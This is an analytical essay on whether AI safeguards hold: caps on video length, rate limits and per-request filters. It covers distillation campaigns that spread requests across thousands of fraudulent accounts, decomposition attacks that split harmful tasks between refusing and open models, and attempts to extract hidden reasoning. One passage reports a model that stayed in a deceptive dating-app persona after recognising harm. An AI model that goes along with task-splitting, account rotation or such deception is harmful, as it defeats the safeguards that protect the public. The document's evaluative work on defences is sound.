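A video can be harmful even when every frame in it is acceptable. A picture of a hand near a stove is unremarkable, but a sequence that shows a child reaching for the flame may be harmful. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a common type of filter that scores individual frames and blocks the clip if any score is too high. Shuffling the frames does not change the highest score, so a filter that checks every frame this way must give a harmful clip and its harmless shuffled version the same verdict.

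To check that people see the difference, the researchers showed 61 such clips to participants in an online study. Participants judged that 70.6 per cent of the clips should be blocked when the frames were in order, 16.0 per cent when they were shuffled, and 9.8 per cent when they saw only one frame. Here the permitted pieces are the frames of a single output, and putting them in order makes the harmful whole.

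The gap was also easy to exploit. For harms that consist of a sequence of actions, plain requests from an existing benchmark produced a harmful clip that passed the filter for 32.7 per cent of 52 targets, with four attempts at each. Dividing the request into scenes did not raise this rate significantly. Cao and colleagues used open video models and a filter they rebuilt from public tools, so the figure does not describe any commercial service. It also depends on the filter's strictness threshold, which they set using only 30 harmless clips. Other plausible thresholds gave rates from 27 to 62 per cent.

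*TrajShield* (2026), which proposes a defence, similarly distinguishes risks that are visible in the request from those that appear only as the video unfolds. A filter that reads the frames in order can catch some of the latter. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied video that viewers watch while the model is still generating it, and measured how many harmful frames reached them before the system stopped. Each video had 81 frames and lasted about 5 seconds. With no defence, viewers of the unsafe videos would have seen 46.25 harmful frames on average. When a model that understands video checked every segment, the average fell to 0.91.

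Checking everything takes a lot of computation, so the researchers added a small detector that uses the generator's internal state to select which segments the larger model should check. With this detector, 2.35 harmful frames got through on average, and the larger model examined only about one-fifteenth as many frames of harmless videos. Harmful sequences of actions remained the hardest category to catch, with an average of 3.89 harmful frames getting through.

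The same study shows why a filter on requests is no substitute. The filter blocked 97.9 per cent of 374 explicitly unsafe requests, but only 21.8 per cent of 509 requests that had a harmful purpose but whose wording didn't mention the harm. About a fifth of those 509 requests produced harmful video.

Features that extend a clip have a safety advantage, although they remove the cap on duration. When Google extends a Veo clip, it treats the result as a newly generated video and has the joined footage on its own computers, where a filter could check the whole sequence in order. The provider loses that opportunity if customers download separate clips and join them on their own computers. A tight cap on duration could make matters worse by leading more customers to do this.

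### Harmful media that is short or small

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The US Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. The recording lasted less than a minute. Under a 10-second cap on synthetic speech, its maker would have had to join a handful of clips, and the pauses between sentences would have hidden the joins. A phone system played the same recording on every call, so reaching thousands of people required nothing more from the AI service.

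A single picture can do harm without being combined with anything else. In May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and US share prices dipped briefly before officials said there had been no explosion. A cap on duration doesn't apply to a photograph, and a cap on resolution might have helped the forger, because blur hides mistakes and people expect a hurried photograph of an emergency to be of poor quality.

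To prevent harms like these, a provider has to recognise that an individual output is harmful, and current systems do so unreliably. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested models that generate video with sound, using 11,024 harmful requests that combined different kinds of input. Every model produced some harmful results, and the most effective combination of inputs varied by model.

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The police believed that the fraudsters had added synthetic voices to existing footage of the real people. If so, a cap on the length of generated video would have made little difference, and Google's decision to withhold speech editing was more relevant to this kind of fraud. A cap could matter more when fraudsters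 have to generate the video itself, because a convincing meeting lasts far longer than 8 seconds and has to keep several faces and voices consistent.

### Where a size cap still adds work

A fake 20-minute documentary made from 8-second clips needs 150 clips and 149 joins, and at each join a viewer might notice that a face or a room has changed. With 15-second clips, it needs 80. With Veo's extension feature, it needs only nine long videos. Making them still takes about 170 requests, but the software does all the joining except for eight joins made by hand.

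Money is a weaker obstacle. TechRepublic puts the price of 720p video from Omni 1.1 at about $0.10 a second, so 20 minutes of footage would cost about $120, plus the cost of failed attempts. The remaining cost is mostly labour. Someone has to write the script, reject clips in which a character has changed, and edit the rest, and TechRepublic expects that complex projects will still need editing software. That work may discourage a casual prankster, but a well-funded propaganda team probably already has editors who can do it.

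Newer models are reducing this labour too. According to Oberoi, Google says that characters, props and settings in Omni 1.2 "stay consistent from shot to shot", including when a user extends a clip. Google is describing its own product, and the experiments on image editing suggest that drift has not disappeared. But new product features and research are both making it easier to join pieces.

A cap on duration protects most where viewers expect an unbroken recording, such as security-camera footage or an interview filmed in one take. A cut would look suspicious, so a forger cannot hide a change of face or room behind a new camera angle. Veo's extension feature can produce an unbroken recording of up to 148 seconds. For a longer one, the forger must join clips without viewers noticing or use a model without the cap.

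## Do rate limits and usage quotas hold?

A tight size cap makes a user send more requests, and a rate limit controls how fast the user can send them. If a video service allowed each account 20 requests a day, the 170 requests for the fake documentary would take eight and a half days. A usage quota is a rate limit over a longer period, such as a month. Rate limits and quotas only delay the user, which helps if the provider notices in the meantime, or if the user gives up or runs out of money.

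### How long a limit delays a task

Suppose a task needs n answers, each account may have r answers a day, and the user has m accounts. Together the accounts collect r × m answers a day, so the task takes

time = n / (r × m) days

| Answers needed (n) | Daily limit per account (r) | Accounts (m) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 1 | 3 days |
| 60 | 20 | 10 | About 7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 days |
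| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 day |

The formula assumes the allowance refills steadily. If each account gets all 20 answers at midnight, a user with ten accounts needs only six answers from each and can finish as fast as the model replies.

The provider sets r, the limit per account, but the user has much control over m, the number of accounts. A user who opens ten times as many accounts cancels out a limit ten times tighter. A rate limit also doesn't cap the total, because a patient user can keep collecting outputs.

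Real limits are much looser than those in the table. Anthropic's lowest standard tier for Claude Fable 5.2 allows 100,000 output tokens a minute, so one customer could collect 60 answers of 1,000 tokens each in under a minute, and a million in about a week. The tier's $500 monthly spending cap would stop the customer before they reached a million, because it would pay for that many only if each answer cost a twentieth of a cent, far less than providers charge for their largest models.

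Rate limits and usage quotas do little to stop a harmful task that takes only a few requests. Published tests of decomposition attacks use roughly six to twelve requests per task. To spread twelve requests over a month, a provider would have to limit each customer to one request every two and a half days, and the student writing about canals would spend most of the term waiting for answers. A limit that ordinary users can tolerate can therefore delay only harms that need a large volume of output.

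### Copying a model from its answers

The largest documented case of this kind is distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a company can also collect answers from a competitor's model without permission and use them to train a rival. Many of the requests look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) paraphrases a typical one, a request for careful, well-explained data analysis.

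In that February report, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. At about the same time, Google reported a much smaller campaign of just over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

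The numbers grew in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) summarises an earlier letter, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic made that accusation. OpenAI disclosed a campaign against it in September, and *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports the number of users and prompts.

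Dividing the exchanges by the number of accounts and days gives a rough idea of how busy each account was.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
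| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The averages for the longer periods are probably too low, because Anthropic banned some accounts partway through and others replaced them. Even so, the highest figure is one request every 100 seconds, while Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows 4,000 a minute. The limits on the older models that Alibaba used may have been different, but these accounts were probably far below them.

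Some accounts may have had tighter quotas. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If one subscription's quota ran out, they could move on to the next.

The companies had other reasons to use thousands of accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Spreading the traffic across accounts also made each one look more ordinary and reduced the effect of each ban. Anthropic found that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

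### How the providers noticed

Anthropic noticed the early campaigns partly because of their volume. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

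Bans did not end the campaigns. According to the law and policy site Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The letter seen by Reuters counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, and the September report counted 151 million from May to July. Unless Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed, more than 120 million of those exchanges took place after 5 June.

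In at least one case, a filter seems to have done more than rate limits to prevent copying. Anthropic reported that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because safeguards on that subject spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

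### Disputed accusations and uncertain harm

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations groundless in September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the story in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The expert quoted in the article, Tian Feng, saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well.

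The evidence about who was responsible varies. Anthropic described several kinds of technical evidence and said it had high confidence in its conclusions. The joint advisory also named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the campaign, but Johnson noted that it cited no technical evidence. For judging rate limits, who was responsible matters less than the counts, since somebody collected the answers in any case. Those counts come from the records of companies that compete with the accused.

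It is also unclear how dangerous the copies are. Google called distillation theft of intellectual property, which is a commercial harm. Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety risk, because its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. It says that in its own research, such a model could help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. If so, someone can turn millions of harmless answers into a system that will answer harmful questions. Anthropic published no figures from this research, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is.

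Several distillation campaigns also sought the model's private reasoning, which providers hide or summarise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes this as the model's internal record of working through a task, and explains that it can help others reproduce the model's abilities. Because this reasoning is not a permitted output, obtaining it is closer to a jailbreak than to a decomposition attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had allowed it.

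Another unknown is how many answers a distiller needs. Anthropic says it achieved large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but does not say how many fewer. If a distiller could get nearly the same result from 1 million answers as from 151 million, the provider would need a limit about 150 times tighter to cause the same delay.

### Messages and articles in bulk

Bulk messaging also depends on volume. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as people on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Users who had used up an allowance had to pay for further messages.

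That averages about 117 messages a minute, or 3 per cent of the requests that Anthropic now allows a single customer on its lowest standard tier. The studio rotated through many accounts from resellers, but it could have stayed within the published request limit with one account.

A much lower limit would have slowed the studio down, but it would also have blocked an honest companion app with 25,000 users, which might send just as many messages. The content of the messages did little to distinguish the two, because the studio's instructions to the model looked like those for ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. In a few cases, such as when a user mentioned a serious illness, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

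For political propaganda, attracting readers may be harder than writing enough text. Anthropic removed an account that was used to write for about 70 fake news sites, and it traced the account to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If each article takes 1,000 tokens, a customer on the lowest standard tier could generate that many in an hour and a half. Yet most of the articles attracted little visible interest from real readers, despite more than 250 fake accounts set up to comment on them.

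Anthropic found that the material reached the largest real audiences when state media distributed it. One employee of a Russian state outlet used Claude to prepare captions, headlines and scripts for live television, at least some of which aired. A broadcaster with an audience needs only a few items a day, so a rate limit would hardly affect it.

### What a delay is worth

A rate limit helps most when n/(r × m), the time needed to collect the answers, is longer than the time the provider needs to detect and stop the user. The campaign against OpenAI began by 1 July, and OpenAI stopped it on 28 July. In those 27 days, one account limited to 1,000 answers a day could have collected 27,000, less than 3 per cent of a million, while a thousand such accounts could have collected 27 million. Someone who started on 1 July and needed only 60 answers, at 20 a day, would have finished by 4 July.

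A limit can also help with detection, because an account that keeps reaching it stands out. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. This catches a distiller with a few busy accounts, but it would have missed the users in OpenAI's case, who sent an average of four prompts each over two days.

Delay is especially useful against distillation because the model being copied goes out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that needed 1,000 days to collect its answers would end up with a copy of a model that its competitors had long since replaced. Delay helps less against someone collecting dangerous facts about chemistry, because those facts stay useful.

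A tighter limit also raises a distiller's costs. To collect a million answers in 30 days, a distiller needs 34 accounts if each is limited to 1,000 answers a day, and 334 if the limit is 100. How much this deters distillers depends on the price of an extra account, which is low for anyone with a supply of stolen payment cards. Honest customers face the same limit and usually have only one account, so a tighter limit can hurt them more than it hurts the distiller.

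A limit can do more against attackers who have to find a method by trial and error. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. With a limit of 20 requests a day, one account would need more than 600 days to send that many.

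Claude rejected the vast majority of those attempts, so the search left thousands of failures for the provider to find, whereas a decomposition attack may leave none. Few ordinary customers have thousands of requests rejected, so a provider can set a far stricter limit on rejected requests than on requests in general. OpenAI's tally of risky requests works on a similar principle. But the searcher needs to find a working method only once. The company in Anthropic's example later used the techniques that had worked in a larger campaign, where a limit on rejected requests would have been much less of an obstacle.

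A provider can also make each answer less useful for training another model. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds.

### Putting image tools behind payment

Charging for access in effect sets a quota of zero for everyone who doesn't pay. The social network X tried this in January 2026, after users had used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women and children to show them undressed or in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

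On 9 January, Grok's public account on X began refusing image requests from users without a paid subscription. The New York Times, which had been counting the images, reported that their number fell significantly. But people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims and said it had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

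Requiring payment reduced the volume and gave X a billing record for the users who remained. It did not protect a woman whose harasser was willing to subscribe, because one altered photograph is enough to humiliate someone. Within a week, X announced a content restriction instead. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying users. Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts.

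## Do per-request filters hold when a task is split?

The content restriction X adopted for Grok is a per-request filter, which can stop only the requests that reach it. A user who splits a task can send the harmless parts to a model with strict filters and do the harmful part elsewhere. Researchers have tested this tactic since 2024, mainly with computer code and biology questions. The filters often stopped some parts, but the attacker usually still did better than with a weak model alone.

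### Combining a strong model with a weak one

Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A strong model refuses the harmful part, and a weak model that accepts it cannot do the difficult part, so neither completes the task alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult parts to strong models (Claude 3 and DALL-E 3) and the harmful parts to weak open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They ran their tests in April and May 2024.

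A person worked out the split in advance for two kinds of task. In one, the researchers had the strong model write an ordinary program and the weak model add a deliberate security flaw. In the other, they had DALL-E 3 draw a particular scene with clothed people and an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, edit it into a nude image.

The other two tasks were writing hacking scripts and writing tweets meant to turn particular Twitter users against a politician. Neither had an obvious way to be split, so the weak model proposed three harmless tasks that resembled the harmful one. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples.

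The table gives success rates in per cent. The "weak, split" column shows what happened when the weak model did every part itself.

| Task | Weak and strong models | Weak alone | Weak, split | Strong alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Nude images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
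| Nude images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Nude images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 54.0 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Tweets aimed at one user | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Tweets aimed at two users | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

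Combining models helped in every row, but by very different amounts. Claude 3 Opus refused every request for flawed code, yet its ordinary programs raised Llama 2 70B's success rate from 2 to 43 per cent. For tweets aimed at one user, most of the gain came from splitting the task, and the strong model added less than 4 percentage points.

The weak model also has to comply with the request. Llama 2 13B's success rate on flawed code never exceeded 4 per cent, largely because it refused more than 80 per cent of the requests to add the flaw. Such refusals are a fragile safeguard, since anyone who can download a model can train them out of it with modest effort.

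The image results are the most solid because the researchers judged the pictures themselves, in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced each one. For the code and the scripts, GPT-4 read each program and judged whether it would work, but nobody ran the programs. In the tweet experiment, GPT-4 also played the Twitter users, whose tweet histories came from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation, so the results show what one model predicted about fake users.

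Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a better jailbreak might have beaten the combination on some tasks. Later researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released after the tests began, did not refuse the paper's example hacking tasks, so an attacker using those models would not have needed to split them.

### Why one provider cannot see the whole task

The researchers ran the weak language models on their own computers. Anthropic received requests for ordinary programs, which its filters correctly allowed. A weak model added the flaw later, on a machine that Anthropic could not inspect. If the weak model had run on another company's service, that company would have seen the request to add a flaw, but Anthropic would still have seen only the ordinary request.

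A provider that tests only its own model before release also misses harm that comes from combining models. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus each succeeded at most about 3 per cent of the time on the flawed-code task, so each would have looked nearly harmless alone. A test of the pair can also go out of date even if the strong model doesn't change, because another developer may release a better weak one. Jones and colleagues therefore want providers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is on sale.

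A rate limit obstructed the researchers more than any other cap. The tweet experiment used prompts of tens of thousands of tokens, and testing one strong model took days. The limit would hinder an attacker with one target less, because they would need only a few requests, while the researchers ran hundreds of attempts.

A provider would find it hard to refuse the harmless part as well. Narayanan and Kapoor explained why in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), using the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The danger is in the linked page or the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

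Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse outputs that are harmful no matter how they are used. They also consider a ban on all nude images a reasonable tradeoff, because most users lose little by it. DALL-E 3 had such a ban, but closing the gap that Jones and colleagues found would have required it to refuse images of clothed people too.

### Measuring misuse uplift

An attack can have a high success rate even if the strong model contributes nothing, because the weak model may be able to do the task alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, isolate the strong model's contribution, which they call misuse uplift:

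misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

On flawed code, Claude 3 Opus raised Llama 2 70B's success rate by about 41 percentage points. It raised Mixtral 8x7B's by only 6 points, because Mixtral already succeeded a quarter of the time.

A good test of uplift needs tasks that weak models cannot do and that strong models can do but refuse. Existing tests did not meet all these conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions in WMDP, the set that Glukhov and colleagues used to measure leakage. Brown and colleagues therefore built a new set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which they released in June 2025 and revised in April 2026. They started with WMDP biology questions and discarded the unsuitable ones in stages.

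| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 rewrites WMDP questions to make them harder and more dangerous | 4,800 |
| Three strong models with few refusals all choose the same answer | 4,042 |
| A Claude Sonnet model refuses the question | 1,227 |
| Weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five attempts | 50 |

The last step removed about 96 per cent of the questions that Claude had refused. If the weak models had been guessing among four options, around 63 per cent should have remained. Either the weak models knew many of the answers or the wording of the options revealed them. So for most of these questions, a small open model could supply nearly all of what Claude withheld by refusing to pick an option.

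Brown and colleagues then attacked seven strong models, allowing up to 12 requests per question. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question, sent the pieces to the strong model and chose a final answer. In an improved version of the attack, the weak model used more pieces and had extra training in splitting questions. The table compares both versions with the best of four jailbreaks for each model, again in per cent.

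| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split | Split, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

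Splitting a task was most effective against the models that refused most often. GPT-5 went from 1.3 per cent to between 45 and 51 per cent, while o3-mini, which already answered most questions, gained about 4 percentage points. Jailbreaks worked at least as well as splitting against the models that refused less often, but worked poorly against GPT-5. This suggests that splitting matters more as providers get better at stopping jailbreaks.

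The rise from 1.3 to 50.6 per cent makes GPT-5's contribution look larger than it was, because a refusal scores zero while guessing among four options gets 25 per cent. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions and answered all the pieces itself, it scored between 28 and 33 per cent. Compared with that, GPT-5 added between 12 and 23 points.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3 per cent of the smaller questions, so its safeguards also caught many of the pieces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42 per cent. Half of the pieces may be enough to rule out the wrong options in a multiple-choice test, but someone building a device or writing a program would have more trouble with half of them missing.

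The filters can also be judged by how an attacker would do without them. The three strong models used to set the answers got all 50 questions right, because an answer counted as right when they agreed on it. An attacker who faced GPT-5's refusals got about half right. On this test, the refusals lowered the attacker's score well below what a fully willing strong model would have allowed, but it was still well above chance.

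The benefit was smaller in cybersecurity, where Brown and colleagues wrote 15 questions and found only a modest uplift, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### Can the biology questions be trusted?

With only 50 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way if the questions are treated as a sample from a larger set. The paper's margins of about 2 points seem to reflect variation between repeated runs on the same questions. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the percentages themselves because the paper tested every method on the same questions. Sampling error could not plausibly explain GPT-5's rise from 1.3 per cent.

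The answer key is a more serious weakness. No biologist confirmed it, and Brown and colleagues treated agreement among DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 as evidence that an answer was correct. The three models may share mistakes, and the last filter would tend to keep questions with a wrong key, because it keeps those a weak model fails, and a weak model that gives the true answer would be marked wrong. If only 1 per cent of the 1,227 refused questions had a wrong key, those 12 questions could make up almost a quarter of the final 50.

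Across ten models, scores on the new questions had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on other difficult biology tests, compared with 0.11 for the original WMDP biology questions. The new questions therefore seem to measure something related to skill in biology, though strong models making the same mistakes could also produce part of this correlation.

The paper also has two inconsistencies. The three rounds of question-writing described in its appendix add up to 7,500 candidates, not 4,800. The main text gives o3's refusal rate as above 90 per cent, which does not fit its score of 31.3 per cent when asked directly. Brown and colleagues share the questions only under controlled access, for safety reasons, so few outsiders can check them.

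Even with a perfect answer key, picking the right option would be only a proxy for harm, as in the earlier test by Glukhov and colleagues. Neither test included a comparison with a search engine.

### When the weak model catches up

Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a good home computer. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with much larger open models, using six pieces per question. These are the results for three of the four larger models, in per cent.

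| Open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

Help from GPT-5 raised Qwen2.5 72B's score by 10 points and did not raise Qwen3 235B's. Llama gained far more, but its score without GPT-5 was low partly because it refused some requests. Qwen3's score may overstate its ability, since a Qwen3 model helped create the answer key.

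Misuse uplift measures what the filtered model adds, so it shows how much a better filter could achieve. A low uplift does not mean that the public is safer, because a filter on one model cannot prevent a task that an open model can do alone. GPT-5 added nothing to Qwen3 235B because the open model could already answer nearly three-quarters of the questions, which is worse for public safety than a small model scoring 30 per cent.

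The strong model may still help in ways this test does not measure. Brown and colleagues point out that a provider's hardware might produce 100 tokens a second while the attacker's machine produces one, and that a commercial service can include tools or private data. An attacker might therefore want access to a model even if it is no more capable than an open one.

### Refusals in a newer test

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, covered a wider range of subjects. They used an open model with its refusals removed to split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions. Eight models answered these 3,000 questions in separate conversations, and the open model combined the answers.

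The eight models answered almost 90 per cent of the questions without refusal. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8 per cent outright and partly refused another 19.2 per cent, the highest rate of partial refusal in the group. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1 per cent outright.

Outright refusals seem to have protected better than partial ones. AI judges usually rated the combined answers from DeepSeek's model as less useful to an attacker, and Liao and colleagues link this to the pieces it withheld. GPT-5.2's combined answers remained competitive with the other models' despite its partial refusals. A partial refusal can include a warning and still give the attacker something to use, so it offers poor protection against someone collecting fragments.

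Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to provide more useful pieces. But the judges only chose the better of two combined answers, which does not show that any of the plans would have worked. Liao and colleagues also left out pairs on which fewer than three of the four judges agreed.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect larger models to be more useful. Suppose the text used to train a model contains the scattered ingredients of a harmful whole. Liao and colleagues compare the real model with an ideal one that reproduces the patterns in this text perfectly. The theorem limits the gap between the risks that the two models' answers will combine into something forbidden:

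difference in risk ≤ √(kΔ/2)

Here k is the number of answers and Δ measures, in nats, how far the real model's answers are from the ideal model's. Larger models generally have a smaller Δ, so their risk must be closer to the ideal model's risk. With five answers and a Δ of 0.01, the two risks differ by at most 16 percentage points.

If Δ reaches 0.4, the limit for five answers is 100 points, so the theorem rules nothing out. A real answer may run to several hundred tokens, and tiny differences on each token could easily add up to 0.4. The theorem explains why better models might give more useful pieces, but not how much more useful. It also gives no reason to expect harm if the ingredients are missing from the training text.

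### What the attacker has to supply

Splitting a task requires a plan, meaning a list of the right questions. In the experiment on flawed code, a person devised one plan and the researchers reused it for 300 cases. Brown and colleagues left the planning to Qwen2.5-7B. Their improved version, which included training Qwen to divide harmless exam questions, raised the score against o3 from 52 to 69 per cent. The same training gave no clear benefit when Qwen had to answer the pieces itself, so Qwen had learned to ask better questions without learning more biology.

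This weakens but does not refute the argument that an attacker must already be an expert to know what to ask. Someone answering a four-option question can use the options to work out what to look up, but an open-ended project comes with no such list.

Splitting a task also makes the results less accurate. When GPT-4.1 would answer a question directly, Brown and colleagues got better results by asking it the whole question than by splitting the question and having Mixtral 8x22B combine the answers. Each piece loses some of the original context, and Mixtral can misread or misuse the answers it receives. Attackers therefore split tasks to get around refusals.

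The user also has to judge whether the answers are right. Jones and colleagues admit that, without help from a language model, some of them struggled to tell whether the code in their experiment was correct, even though they were computer scientists at Berkeley and the tasks were at the level of an advanced programming class. A beginner would find this harder and would have no reason to suspect a wrong answer that sounded confident.

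Splitting a task helps an attacker more when the result is easy to test. Someone can run a program, see if it works, and ask for corrections, but there is no such quick test in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the hardest steps for a would-be bioterrorist are obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, not finding information. Language models can give advice on those steps too, but the attacker needs a laboratory to test that advice.

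In all these experiments, a weak model did the remaining work of assembly, which took only a single edit for the images and the flawed code. None of the experiments required combining dozens of parts that had to fit together.

### How errors accumulate

If each piece is correct with probability p, and a task needs n pieces that succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them are correct is

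p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If each piece has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, all the pieces will be correct 74 per cent of the time in a six-piece task, but only 21 per cent of the time in a thirty-piece task. Published tests are closer to the six-piece case. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, divides each task into three to nine pieces, with an average of six. Success on tasks of that size is weak evidence of success on projects with thirty pieces or more.

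The formula treats every piece as equally difficult, which is rarely true. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that errors concentrate on a few hard steps. If 27 of the 30 pieces are always right and the other three are right half the time, the average accuracy is still 95 per cent, but the chance of getting everything right drops from 21 to 12.5 per cent. But an attacker who knows which three pieces are difficult can focus on checking those, and fixing them makes success certain.

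Small improvements in accuracy also make a large difference over a long task. Raising the accuracy on each piece from 95 to 99 per cent lifts the chance of getting thirty pieces right from 21 to 74 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point about language models in general, and also reports that models make more mistakes when the conversation contains their earlier ones. Letting a model reason before it answers reduces that effect. Asking for each piece in a fresh conversation, as in a decomposition attack, should also keep the model from seeing its earlier mistakes.

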